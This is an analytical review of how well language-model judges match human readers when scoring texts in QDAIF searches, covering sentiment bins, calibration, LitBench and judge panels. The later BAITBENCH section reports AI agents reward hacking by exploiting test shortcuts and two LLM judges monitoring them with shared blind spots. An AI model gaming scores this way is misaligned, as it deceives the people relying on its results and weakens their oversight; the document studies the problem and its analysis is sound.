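Anchoring the score in human ratings brings back some of the work that AI feedback was supposed to save, but checking the score takes little time. A check with 100 texts and three ratings each needs 300 ratings, about as many as the QDAIF human study collected, which is five hours of reading at one minute per text. Fitting a quality score to human comparisons takes much longer. Even 2,000 comparisons, the rough minimum for Gao and colleagues' small reward models, would take about 67 hours at the same pace, since each comparison requires reading two texts.

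Small panels are a more serious weakness. With three readers, the winning rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so one person can decide the result. Researchers could even make a judge pass by choosing careless readers, which is why Calderon and colleagues want studies to report how well the readers agree. The test by Omar and colleagues offers a partial remedy. It doesn't depend on who rated which text, so 100 people could rate three texts each instead of three people rating 100 each. Testing groups of readers separately would take more ratings, because each group needs at least three per text.

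Ratings also become outdated, since a search can reach texts unlike any that people have rated. The updates in Ding and colleagues' experiments address this for diversity, but their schedule may be wrong for quality. In a run of 2,000 iterations, the last update would come at iteration 1,000. The researchers collect less feedback later because the learned axes become more robust. A quality score is likely to become less reliable as the search exploits it, so at least one check should come near the end. If readers find a fault and the researchers correct the score, the program also has to rescore the existing elites, or an overrated text could keep its bin because of its old score.

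## Whether judge and readers agree across the range of sentiment

Sentiment should be easy for a language model to judge. QDAIF's judge was 96 per cent accurate on a standard sentiment test, and every judge that Omar and colleagues tried on restaurant reviews was an acceptable substitute for a reader. But the standard test only involves classifying sentences as positive or negative, while in an archive with 20 bins the judge must also place the texts in between. The human study in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* is small, but the appendix includes the texts with their bins and human labels, so we can check where along the scale the judge and readers agree.

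### The human study

The study covers 28 experiments. Twenty-four test eight methods (the four simpler ones and four versions of QDAIF) on three tasks: Opinions, Stories by genre and Stories by ending. The other four are the Opinions experiments that used embedding similarity. From each experiment's five runs, the researchers took the one with the median QD score and chose five texts from its final archive. Six annotators split the 140 texts so that two of them independently read each one, which produced 280 annotations.

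The five texts came from bins 0, 6, 9, 13 and 19, or from the nearest filled bin if one of these was empty. An annotator gave each text a quality rating and one of three labels. For Opinions the labels were negative, positive and neutral, and the instructions were to use neutral only for texts with no negative or positive element. To compare these labels with the archive, the researchers counted bins 0 to 8 as the judge's first category, bins 9 and 10 as neutral, and bins 11 to 19 as its second category.

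Annotators saw the texts and instructions but no scores. However, they were co-authors and selected colleagues, and anyone who had helped build the archives would probably have known that each set of five was meant to span the scale. This could have raised the agreement a little. The three labels are also much coarser than the 20 bins, so the study can't show whether the judge orders two negative texts correctly.

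The labels are also used to calculate the human QD score. For each label that an annotator found in a set, the researchers averaged the quality ratings of the texts with that label, then added up these averages and scaled the total to a maximum of 1. The score is therefore higher when a set contains all three kinds of text, whether or not they are in the right bins. On Opinions, the set from Fixed-Few-Shot scored 1.000, although the judge agreed with the annotators on only 70 per cent of its labels. A high human QD score is good evidence that a collection is varied, but weaker evidence that readers will find the texts in the "slightly negative" bin slightly negative.

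### What the 73 per cent covers

Over all tasks, the judge's label matched an annotator's 73 per cent of the time, as often as the two annotators matched each other. By the usual standard, the judge therefore seems to be as good as a person. The result is less clear when the published rates for each task are added up without the embedding experiments.

| Task | Judge and annotator agree | Two annotators agree |
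|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 58 of 80 (73%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Stories, genre | 57 of 80 (71%) | 31 of 40 (78%) |
| Stories, ending | 59 of 80 (74%) | 23 of 40 (58%) |
| All | 174 of 240 (73%) | 88 of 120 (73%) |

On Opinions, the annotators agreed with each other clearly more often than the judge agreed with them. Corrected for chance, agreement is about 0.59 between judge and annotator and 0.77 between the two annotators. On endings, the judge agreed with the annotators more often than they agreed with each other, because people often disagreed about whether a story ended well. When a spy plants a bomb and escapes, for example, the ending is happy or tragic depending on whose side the reader takes. The two averages are equal because they combine a task on which the judge does worse than people with a task on which people often disagree.

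The researchers report two more favourable figures. The judge's agreement rises to 82 per cent on texts that both annotators labelled alike, and to 95 per cent on those where the shared label was not neutral. Both figures match the individual labels, which give 72 of 88 texts and 57 of 60. The 95 per cent therefore covers half of the 120 texts and excludes every text that either annotator called neutral. Both annotators called 28 texts neutral, and the judge had put only 15 of those in a neutral bin.

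*Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026), a study of Turkish sentiment analysis, warns against this kind of filter because dropping neutral texts leaves a model with the simpler problem of telling positive from negative. With all three classes included, the best large language model reached an accuracy of 0.773. The best of the smaller models trained for the task recognised only about 61 per cent of the neutral texts, and most of the large language models did substantially worse.

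### Agreement from bin to bin

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* does not break down agreement by bin. The table below is an independent count from the labels in its appendix, covering all eight Opinions sets in which the judge answered questions. Each row has 16 labels, two for each of eight texts.

| Bin | Sentiment score | Judge's label | Annotators: negative | Annotators: neutral | Annotators: positive | Matches |
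|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.005 | negative | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 of 16 |
| 6 | 0.04 to 0.05 | negative | 7 | 7 | 2 | 7 of 16 |
| 9 | 0.20 to 0.50 | neutral | 2 | 11 | 3 | 11 of 16 |
| 13 | 0.95 to 0.96 | positive | 0 | 7 | 9 | 9 of 16 |
| 19 | above 0.995 | positive | 0 | 1 | 15 | 15 of 16 |

At the two ends of the sentiment range, 31 of the annotators' 32 labels match the judge's, but only 27 of 48 match in the three bins between them. Agreement is lowest in bin 6, where the judge is at least 95 per cent sure of "negative" but fewer than half of the annotators' labels are "negative".

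Widening the neutral category to cover bins 6 to 13 would lower the total number of matches from 58 to 56, because the matches in bin 6 would stay at 7 and those in bin 13 would fall from 9 to 7. These bins mix texts that people find clearly negative or positive with texts that they find neutral, and no boundary between bins can separate the two.

Agreement also dips for stories. In bin 6, the judge's label matches 8 of 16 labels for genre and 8 of 16 for ending, compared with 15 and 14 at the lower end of the scale. The upper end of the genre archive is less reliable than for Opinions, with 11 matches out of 16. One text there isn't a story but praise for one, citing its believable characters and exciting plot, with no hint of love. The judge put it in bin 19, the most romantic, while both annotators called it neutral.

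There is no sign that the search exploited the sentiment score as searches have exploited fitness scores. Only QDAIF used the judge's sentiment score to decide which texts to keep as examples, so if the search had been collecting misplaced texts, its sets should show lower agreement than the others. On Opinions, QDAIF's sets had 31 matches out of 40, against 27 out of 40 for the simpler methods. An error in the sentiment score also helps a text less than an error in the fitness score, because no sentiment score is better than another. A misplaced text gains an advantage only if its new bin is empty or has a weaker elite.

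### The texts on which they differ

On eight of the 40 Opinions texts, the two annotators agreed with each other and disagreed with the judge.

| Bin | Judge's label | What the text expresses | Both annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | negative | Likes vegetables and fruit, finds tofu and seitan boring | positive |
| 6 | negative | Finds vegetables boring, likes tofu but doesn't eat it | neutral |
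| 6 | negative | Dislikes most vegetables, eats some for health, likes green beans | neutral |
| 9 | neutral | Loves vegetables and plant-based foods, except beets | positive |
| 9 | neutral | Dislikes vegetables, but perhaps prefers them cooked to eggs or meat | negative |
| 13 | positive | Asks readers for their opinion and gives none | neutral |
| 13 | positive | Compares vegetable eaters to gardeners and meat eaters to hunters | neutral |
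| 13 | positive | Likes a long list of vegetables, but not all of them | neutral |

The clearest example of the judge's mistake is a text whose writer loves vegetables but adds "I can't stand beets". Most people would read this as a small exception in a clearly positive text, but the judge gave "positive" a probability of at most one half. It seems to have given the complaint at least as much weight as the praise.

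The tofu text is a worse case, since its score of under 0.05 means the judge favoured "negative" by about 20 to 1. The researchers partly defend the judge by pointing out that its question covered plant-based foods as well as vegetables. Tofu and seitan are plant-based foods, so the annotators may have paid too much attention to the vegetables. The researchers also suspect that people give more weight to how a text begins. The other text in bin 9 opens with a flat dislike of vegetables and ends by possibly preferring them to meat, and the annotators went with the opening. The annotators may not have been right in these cases.

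The same defence doesn't work for the text that only asks questions. It begins "What do you think about eating vegetables and plant-based foods?" and never answers. A person can call it neutral, but the judge model must choose between two answers. If it has even a slight preference for "positive", for instance because the text mentions health benefits, normalisation can turn this into a score above 0.95. The same thing probably happened to the text that praises a story and ended up as the most romantic in its archive.

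The annotators' neutral label is also ambiguous. According to the instructions, it was for texts with no element of the other two classes, but annotators also used it for texts with plenty of both. For example, both annotators gave the label to a text whose writer likes vegetables but would rather have scrambled eggs for breakfast. The judge also rated this text neutral, placing it in bin 9. The human labels therefore don't separate balanced opinions from no opinion any better than the sentiment score does.

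### Disagreement among people

Some of the disagreement in the middle of the range may come from the texts themselves. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examined 14 sets of texts that people had labelled for research. It compared language models with one human coder at a time, and separated the texts on which the remaining coders disagreed from those on which they agreed. The models agreed with people much less on the disputed texts, and also less with one another. On this view, much of what looks like model error is ambiguity in the text or the instructions.

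People find it hard to distinguish neutral text from positive or negative text. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports 1,448 cases in a set of Setswana tweets where one annotator chose negative and another neutral, and 420 where one chose positive and another neutral. Political comment in Setswana is often indirect or ironic, so a criticism can look like a statement of fact. The negative–neutral confusion also increased in later batches, which suggests that tired or hurried annotators contributed to it.

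In financial news, positive and neutral texts are the hardest to tell apart. *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025) reports that annotators agreed on 98.7 per cent of choices between positive and negative and 94.2 per cent between negative and neutral, but only 75.2 per cent between positive and neutral. Companies routinely describe themselves in glowing terms, and readers differ on whether to count this as good news. The language models' most common error was also to call a neutral text positive. GPT-4.1, when asked to answer without reasoning first, made this error on about 14 per cent of all the texts.

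Ambiguity explains less of the disagreement in the QDAIF study. Of the 80 Opinions labels, 22 differ from the judge's. Only six of these are on texts that divided the annotators, where the judge could not have agreed with both. The other 16 are on the eight texts in the table above, where the annotators agreed with each other but not with the judge. The numbers are small, though, and two people may agree by chance on a text that would split a larger group.

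### Certainty and strength

The researchers chose uneven bins because they suspected the judge was poorly calibrated. A token probability might be expected to measure either of two things, which are easy to confuse.

As a probability, a sentiment score s is calibrated if

P(a reader calls the text positive | score = s) = s,

when the reader has to choose between positive and negative. A text with mild but unmistakable dislike should then get a score close to 0, because nearly everyone would choose "negative". As a measure of strength, the same text should score perhaps 0.35. No single number can do both jobs. The judge's fine-tuning included many classification tasks in which the right answer was a single word, and this would teach it to predict the label rather than the strength.

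In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), language models' toxicity scores correlated less well with human labels than their sentiment scores did. One possible reason is that the toxicity labels record the share of annotators who found a text toxic, while the models rated how toxic it was.

The Opinions labels allow a rough check of the sentiment score as a measure of strength. Counting negative as 0, neutral as 0.5 and positive as 1, each bin has an average human label, which can be compared with the score at the middle of the bin. A third column gives the score after a conversion that the QDAIF researchers used for one of their baselines, novelty search. For a score s in bin k, which runs from a to b, it is

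t(s) = (k + (s − a) / (b − a)) / 20.

This treats every bin as equally wide. A score of 0.35 in bin 9 becomes (9 + 0.15/0.30) / 20 = 0.475.

| Bin | Sentiment score at the middle | Converted score | Average human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.325 | 0.34 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.475 | 0.53 |
| 13 | 0.955 | 0.675 | 0.78 |
| 19 | 0.9975 | 0.975 | 0.97 |

The raw score is far more extreme than readers' ratings. Texts in bin 6 have a raw score of about 0.045, but people place them on average a third of the way up the scale. The converted score is much closer to readers' ratings, and the bins are in the right order throughout. This is good support for the uneven bins on Opinions, and it means that an archive as a whole runs from negative to positive.

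Texts in the same bin can still vary a good deal in sentiment, which the averages don't show. The eight texts in bin 6 range from two that both annotators called negative, including one whose writer says vegetables "make me gag", to the tofu text, which both called positive. Better bin edges can correct the average, but they can't separate the tofu text from the others, because its score is practically the same as theirs.

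Token probabilities have been unreliable in other measurements too. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports the expected calibration error, which groups a model's answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. When three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters rated how emotionally intense a text is, one way of reading their confidence from token probabilities had errors between 0.19 and 0.33, and another had errors between 0.55 and 0.82. Asking the models to state their confidence in words or numbers gave errors between 0.46 and 0.56, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 did no better, at 0.53. These figures measure a model's confidence in its own answer, which isn't quite what QDAIF uses. Even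 so, they make it hard to defend reading a raw token probability as a percentage without first checking it against human judgement.

### Even and uneven bins compared

The researchers tested their uneven bins by repeating the search on Opinions and the genre archive with 20 bins of equal width. The maximum QD score is 20 with either set of bins, so they could compare the totals.

With equal bins on Opinions, most new texts landed at either end of the scale, and a bin in the middle stayed empty. Uneven bins filled more evenly, had higher top fitness scores and produced a significantly higher QD score. On genre, uneven bins did worse. Most stories collected in the middle of the archive, the horror half lacked stories with high fitness scores, and the QD score was significantly lower than with equal bins. The researchers conclude that the judge's probabilities follow genre more evenly than they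 follow sentiment.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. A QD score is higher when bins are easier to fill, which depends on what the generator tends to write as well as how the judge scores it. Two of the three hand-written Opinions take a clear side, while the hand-written Stories are spy tales with no romance and little horror. A generator that imitates these examples will naturally produce extreme opinions and stories of no particular genre, even if the judge is perfectly calibrated on both.

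With equal bins, the most positive bin for Opinions starts at a score of 0.95, and its elite near the end of the run says that vegetables are full of vitamins but "a little boring". With uneven bins, the last bin starts at 0.995, and the speaker in its elite would rather eat vegetables than meat because they taste better. The second archive would better serve anyone looking for an enthusiastic opinion, so here reading the elites leads to the same choice of archive as the QD score.

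The judge and readers don't agree on genre. In the archive with equal bins, the elites in bins 0, 5, 10 and 15 are all versions of one story, in which a spy steals a politician's jewels and later returns for his money. The version at the horror end adds that trespassers on the politician's property would be shot. The archive with uneven bins begins with a plan to poison a politician and make a stew of his organs, and ends with a spy who discovers a love letter. The equal bins had the higher quality-diversity (QD) score, but the uneven ones seem to offer a reader far more variety. The researchers also notice this, and remark that a steady progression from bin to bin can make the stories more predictable.

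In the human study, annotators labelled some of the texts from the uneven bins but none from the equal ones, so the study can't show which bins better match the differences people perceive. For future work, the researchers suggest fitting the bins to the density of the generated texts. This would make the archive easier to fill, but it wouldn't ensure that neighbouring bins look different to a reader. Fitting the edges to human labels, using averages like those in the table above, would address that more directly.

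### Graded and neutral sentiment in later studies

More recent language models still have trouble with neutral texts. *Large Language Models' Varying Accuracy in Recognizing Risk-Promoting and Health-Supporting Sentiments* (2025) tested three of them on social media messages about HPV vaccination and heated tobacco. On neutral messages about the vaccine, accuracy was 0.31 to 0.39 for Llama, 0.44 to 0.49 for GPT and 0.66 to 0.67 for Gemini. On Twitter messages, Llama reached 0.95 for those in favour of the vaccine and 0.90 for those against it. A forced choice between two words can't fully explain the trouble with neutral texts, because these models could answer "neutral". They gave that answer too often, and most of the errors were messages with a clear position that a model had labelled neutral.

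Other studies seem to show the opposite. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, the models' sentiment scores correlated with average human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90 even on a three-point scale, the least successful it tried. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) ranked texts using people's pairwise comparisons. On one of its datasets, the scores of Qwen-2.5-72B, a model about the size of QDAIF's judge, had a rank correlation of 0.91 with that ranking. Experts who scored the same texts directly reached 0.85.

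The two kinds of result are compatible because a correlation over the whole range depends heavily on the texts at the ends, which models place well. The correlation between the converted score and the average human label is 0.84 across the 40 Opinions texts and 0.56 across the 24 texts in bins 6, 9 and 13 alone. Some of the drop comes from the narrower range, but the lower figure is the relevant one for the middle of the archive, where a text has to be placed among its neighbours.

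The high correlations also come from models that gave a rating, while QDAIF's judge had to choose between two words. On a rating scale, a model can give a mild opinion a middling score, so mildness doesn't have to show up as uncertainty between two words. This may explain part of the difference, though none of these studies tested the same judge on the same texts with both methods.

A model's uncertainty also poorly predicts how much readers will differ. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compares the spread of models' judgements with the spread of people's and concludes that the models match the usual label better than the variation around it. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) ran GPT-4o 20 times, treating each run as a separate participant. The model's average ratings of picture pleasantness correlated with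 people's at 0.89, but the runs differed from one another significantly less than 20 people would. In one text from the QDAIF study, the narrator looks forward to fresh vegetables, dislikes the taste and eats them anyway. One annotator called the text positive and the other called it neutral. The judge's score puts it in bin 9, next to texts that both annotators found neutral, and the archive doesn't mark it as a text on which readers will differ.

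## Whether stronger judges, better prompts or several judges close the gap

The gap between judge and readers matters most for the texts with the highest fitness scores, because those are the ones a search keeps. In the human study of *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, readers' quality ratings rose with the fitness score over most of the scale, but above 0.995 the two no longer moved together. A remedy therefore has to help the judge tell excellent texts from those that only a language model would find excellent, which higher average agreement with readers does not guarantee.

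### Worked examples for the judge

Language models often do a task better when the prompt includes a few solved examples, a technique called few-shot prompting. The QDAIF paper tested this on the genre archive. The judge's prompt included two, four or eight other stories with their genres before the story to be evaluated. Separate runs kept the judge unchanged and used a larger generator. Both experiments started from different seed texts than the main study, which may be why the standard version was rated 3.43 in these experiments and 3.7 in the main study.

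| Version | Average human rating, 1 to 5 | Judge and readers agree on genre |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 13-billion-parameter generator, no examples for the judge | 3.43 | 80% |
| Two examples for the judge | 3.10 | 50% |
| Four examples | 3.93 | 67% |
| Eight examples | 4.03 | 57% |
| 30-billion-parameter generator | 3.60 | 73% |
| 70-billion-parameter generator | 4.03 | 73% |

With two examples, readers liked the stories less and agreed less with the judge about their genre. With four or eight, they liked the stories more but still agreed less with the judge. All the percentages fit whole numbers of labels out of 30, so the fall from 80 to 57 per cent probably means 17 matching labels instead of 24. The fall to 73 per cent with the larger generators would be only two labels, which could easily be chance.

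Quality can rise while agreement falls because the two figures concern different questions. The worked examples accompanied only the question about genre, so they changed which bin each story went into and therefore which stories competed. The judge got no better at recognising a good story because the fitness question did not change.

Suppose the generator writes spy stories well and love stories badly. Stories A and B are spy stories with no romance. A has a fitness score of 0.95 and a human rating of 4.5, and B has a fitness score of 0.92 and a human rating of 4. Story C is an awkward love story with a fitness score of 0.75 and a human rating of 2.5. The archive has one neutral bin and one romance bin.

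| Where the judge puts story B | Elites | Average human rating | Genre labels that match readers' | QD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral bin (correct) | A and C | 3.5 | 2 of 2 | 1.70 |
| Romance bin (wrong) | A and B | 4.25 | 1 of 2 | 1.87 |

The mistake removes the weakest story from the archive and raises both the human rating and the QD score, but a reader who wanted a love story is left with two spy stories.

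Something like this may have happened in the experiment. Judge and readers disagreed most often about stories that the judge called romance, and readers labelled the stories from these runs "horror" or "neutral" more often than "romance". The prompts may have contributed. Every worked example is an obvious horror story or an obvious romance, so none shows how to label a plain spy tale. In all three versions the last example is a romance, and the researchers point out that the order of examples can affect a model's answers. A judge biased towards the last label in its prompt would put too many stories at the romantic end.

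### Larger generators and better starting texts

The larger generators wrote better stories, but the judge was the same as before, and the QD score did not reflect the improvement. The researchers suggest that larger models may produce stories whose genre the judge misreads, though a difference of two labels is thin evidence for that. A better generator can therefore make the archive more useful to readers without narrowing the gap between their judgements and the judge's.

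Better starting texts made a larger difference. The human study results below are averaged over Opinions and the two one-dimensional Stories archives, using the standard way of producing new texts.

| Start of the search | Average human rating | Judge and readers agree on the label | Human QD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that the generator wrote without examples | 2.23 | 60% | 0.383 |
| Three seed texts written by a person | 3.90 | 83% | 0.772 |

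The judge's QD scores were somewhat higher with the seeds, but the difference was within the margin of error. Readers rated the texts 1.67 points higher with the seeds, a larger improvement than they saw from any change to the judge's prompt. Each average rests on only 15 texts. Opinions was an exception with the slower LMX-Replace method, where the search without seeds had the higher rating, 4.3 against 3.7.

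Good starting texts keep stray titles and web addresses out of the early archive, so the judge has fewer chances to let them through. This is an easy way to prevent faults that appear at the start, but it doesn't improve the judge, so it doesn't help with faults that the search discovers later.

### Stronger judges and judges trained on stories

Older evaluations of creative writing had experts apply a structured list of criteria, as in *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2024). Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) consider this method reliable but too expensive for the amount of text that models now produce, so they built *LitBench*, a large test based on the votes of ordinary readers on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt.

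The test has 2,480 pairs of stories written by people for the same prompt, and the judge must pick the one with more votes. Raw votes would be misleading because older stories have had more time to collect them and longer stories tended to win. Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one and the votes differed by at least 25 per cent. They then removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won about equally often. The training set for judges has a further 43,827 pairs, all from before 2023.

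| Judge | Agreement with Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, without special training | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, without special training | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without special training | 73% |
| Trained to give reasons and then choose | 72% |
| Trained to answer only "A" or "B" | 78% |
| Trained to give each story a score | 78% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. Stronger general models clearly do better, but the best ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek all scored between 70 and 73 per cent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't cover the stronger models of 2026. Training judges on readers' choices helped more than making them larger. The trained judges had at most 12 billion parameters, and those that answered only "A" or "B" did about as well with one billion as with several billion.

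The 73 per cent figure already reflects some work on the prompt. Fein and colleagues wrote six versions, some of which asked the judge to consider imagery and tension or to predict which story would get more votes, and used the best one for each family of models. Automatic tools for improving prompts gave worse results than the handwritten versions.

Asking a trained judge to give reasons lowered its accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent, although reasoning usually helps models in mathematics. Fein and colleagues suspect that the reasons add noise. The judges learned to give reasons from explanations written by GPT-4.1. That model agreed with readers on only 70 per cent of the pairs, so the judges may also have learned some of its mistakes.

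Larger training sets did not make up for fewer precautions either. Judges trained on several hundred thousand more pairs levelled off at 65 or 70 per cent, and one strongly favoured the longer story. A search that used that judge as a fitness function would soon fill the archive with padded stories.

The votes also reflect the tastes of Reddit's users, who are reportedly more male and more educated than the general public. People vote for social as well as literary reasons. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, the winners often had a surprising twist or a clever joke. A judge trained on these votes might give high scores to punchlines everywhere, including in the bins for tragic endings. Vote totals also can't show how well individual readers agree. The researchers themselves found it hard to pick a winner in some pairs, so even a careful reader would probably agree with the votes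 well under 100 per cent of the time.

### Trained judges on stories by models

All the stories in this test are by people. Fein and colleagues also tested stories by models, which are what a search has to choose among. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and a trained judge picked the best and the worst of each 64. 46 crowd workers from the United States and Britain compared the two, with 10 to 13 people for each pair. They chose the story the judge had picked as best in 57 per cent of cases and the one it had picked as worst in 41 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had agreed with Reddit votes 73 per cent of the time, did no better than chance on these pairs.

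The drop from 78 to 57 per cent is exaggerated because a Reddit total pools many readers' votes, while each crowd worker voted alone. If every reader had a 58 per cent chance (roughly 57 out of 98) of preferring the better story, most readers in a group of 11 would prefer it about 71 per cent of the time.

But the comparison was also easy, because the best and worst of 64 stories should differ far more than two rivals for a bin usually do. In the preference formula given earlier, a one-point difference means that 73 per cent of readers prefer the better story. Here ln(57/41) is about 0.33, so readers' preferences put the judge's favourite about a third of a point above the story it liked least. Nobody compared the favourite with a typical story, so the judge may have been good at spotting the worst of the 64 but no help in finding the best, which is what a fitness function needs to do.

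The result for Claude is the more worrying one for QDAIF, whose judge also had no training on readers' preferences between stories. It suggests that a judge can agree with readers fairly well on human writing but much less well on a model's writing, where the grammar is sound throughout and the stories differ in subtler ways. Researchers who use a judge in a search should therefore test it on texts from that search, even if it scores highly on a public benchmark.

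*EnGRICH* (2026) trains judges with critiques written by people, which give richer feedback than a choice between two texts. It tests the judges on LitBench, presenting each pair in both orders for a total of 4,960 verdicts, and on 1,959 pairs from a separate benchmark of writing quality. Because the training data include examples from LitBench's own training set, a good result on LitBench would partly reflect familiarity with Reddit users' preferences. The separate benchmark is a better check on whether the skill carries over to other writing. Neither benchmark can show how well the judges would work as a fitness function, because the pairs are fixed and no search has selected the texts for their high scores.

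### When a panel of judges helps

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* suggests using several models as judges, in the hope that they have different blind spots, but does not test this. The idea is sound in principle, but the benefit depends on how much the judges' errors overlap.

If m judges have errors of equal variance σ², and every pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their average score is

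σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

If judges' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging three judges' scores reduces the typical error by 42 per cent, and averaging ten reduces it by 68 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, three judges reduce it by only 18 per cent, and even an unlimited number can't reduce it by more than 29 per cent. Asking the same QDAIF judge several times wouldn't reduce the error, because its scores don't change, and averaging repeated ratings from GPT-4 wouldn't remove its consistent preferences.

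Shared errors matter more in a search. In the earlier example, 2 per cent of candidates had a flaw that raised the judge's score by three standard deviations, and 73 per cent of the winners had that flaw. The table extends the example to three judges whose other errors are unrelated.

| Fitness score | Judges that reward the flaw | Chance that the winner has the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | That judge | 73% |
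| Average of three judges | One of the three | 21% |
| Average of three judges | All three | 82% |

The panel works well against a weakness that only one judge has, but it does worse than a single judge when all three share the weakness. Averaging cancels much of the judges' unrelated error, so ordinary texts get more similar scores and the flawed texts that all three overrate stand out more. Taking the median or lowest of the three scores would protect better against one lenient judge, but it would not protect against a preference that all three share.

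Language models are likely to share preferences, since their makers train them on similar text and often on similar human feedback. Prompts can also lead them to make the same errors. In the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, two copies of one model that read the same conversation seemed to misread the marking scheme in the same way.

### Two judges that agree and are both wrong

The best available figures on overlapping errors come from machine-learning tasks, not prose. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) had seven AI agents predict values in tables of invented data. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the score on a public test but was useless on hidden data. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then read the records of 1,258 runs and decided whether the agent's final solution was reward hacking. They agreed on 93.6 per cent of the runs (kappa 0.872).

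The researchers also obtained 31 human annotations, deliberately concentrated on difficult cases. The annotators did not see the judges' verdicts. In the 25 cases left after the researchers excluded unclear ones, each judge matched the human annotation 19 times (76 per cent). The two judges agreed with each other on 23 cases and matched the human annotation on 18 of those (78 per cent). A second judge's agreement therefore made a verdict barely more trustworthy.

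Both judges were wrong on five of the 25 cases. If each had been right 76 per cent of the time and their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on only one or two. They would have agreed on about 16 cases, and their shared verdict would have been right in 91 per cent of those.

The cases were chosen to be hard, so the figures don't mean that the judges were wrong about a fifth of all the runs. With only 23 cases, the judges' true accuracy on cases like these could be anywhere between about 58 and 90 per cent. The selection is also a little puzzling, because the researchers say they looked especially for cases on which the judges disagreed, yet the judges agreed on nearly all the usable ones.

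Using a model from another company would not necessarily have helped. The researchers had a third judge, GLM-5.2, classify all 1,258 runs, and it agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4 per cent of them and with Claude on 93.5 per cent. They also found no significant sign that the Claude and GPT judges favoured agents from their own families. Some of the errors the judges share may come from their instructions, which said, for example, that reading the test answers was not in itself reward hacking if the agent's final solution did not use them. A person with a stricter view would disagree with judges that followed this rule, however many there were.

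Judging a story is even more open to interpretation than judging whether a program cheated, so I would be wrong to apply the 78 per cent figure to fiction.

Researchers can still run this check before using a panel in a search. They can collect human ratings for a sample of the search's texts, subtract them from each judge's scores on the same scale, and see whether the judges overrate the same texts.

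### Rubrics and comparison in pairs

Another approach is to give the judge a rubric, or marking scheme, that lists what to look for. Zhao and colleagues take this furthest with a search that splits a request into separate requirements for the judge. But Wahi reports that repeated rewrites of a judge's rubric reached a plateau, and that the only reliable gain came from fixing the order in which the judge gave its output. That judge rated code quality, and a model had supplied most of the reference scores, so the result is only weak evidence about judging fiction.

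Across all the models in the LitBench study, a judge's verdict was 14.8 per cent more likely to match readers' votes when its explanation discussed the plot. Most other features of the explanations made little difference. A rubric for stories that directs the judge to the plot might therefore help. But judges may just discuss the plot when one story has a much better plot than the other, and those pairs would be easier to judge.

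A judge that compares two texts directly doesn't have to score each on an absolute scale. This could suit MAP-Elites, which only requires deciding whether a new text is better than the current elite. Judges tend to favour a text because of its position in the prompt, so Fein and colleagues showed the untrained judges each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Doing this in a search would double the number of calls per comparison.

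A less obvious drawback is that a direct comparison can lose a good text. Suppose an excellent story holds a bin, and the judge compares it with ten weaker ones in turn. If the judge is right 73 per cent of the time and its errors are unrelated, the excellent story survives all ten comparisons with a probability of

0.73^10 ≈ 0.04.

At 78 per cent accuracy, the probability is still only 0.08. This figure overstates the danger, because real errors are not independent and a judge should do better against much weaker rivals. With a fixed score, a high-scoring text keeps its place until another scores higher, whether it is excellent or overrated. A model can be trained on pairs to give each story its own score, as one of the two best judges in the LitBench study was. Such a model learns from comparisons, which are easier for readers to make, and gives MAP-Elites a stable number.

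### Gains that readers have confirmed

Many reported improvements in generated writing are based on a model's scores, often from the same model that guided the search. The table separates these improvements from results that people checked.

| Change | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| QDAIF, 70-billion-parameter generator instead of 13 billion | Rating from 3.43 to 4.03 out of 5 | Readers |
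| QDAIF, eight worked examples for the genre question | Rating from 3.43 to 4.03 out of 5 | Readers |
| LitBench, trained judge's best of 64 stories against its worst | 57% of choices against 41% | Readers |
| QDAIF on poetry, against unguided requests | QD score of 130 against 76, out of 250 | GPT-4, which guided the search |
| Zhao and colleagues, revision on the BigGen text tasks | Score from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5 | The judge that guided the search |

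The gains that readers confirmed are modest, and none shows that a better fitness function guides a search to better stories. In one case the generator improved, in another the judge's sorting by genre changed, and in the LitBench study the judge selected from a single batch, with no new stories generated from its choices. The gains in the last two rows may be just as real, but the circularity objection applies to both.

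Training the generator on texts the judge prefers goes further than selection, because it changes the generator itself. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* tested this on the two-dimensional Stories archive. During the search, the researchers took up to ten of the highest-scoring texts from each bin and trained the generator to reproduce them from their original prompts. They hoped the generator would learn to write high-scoring stories while evolution kept the archive varied.

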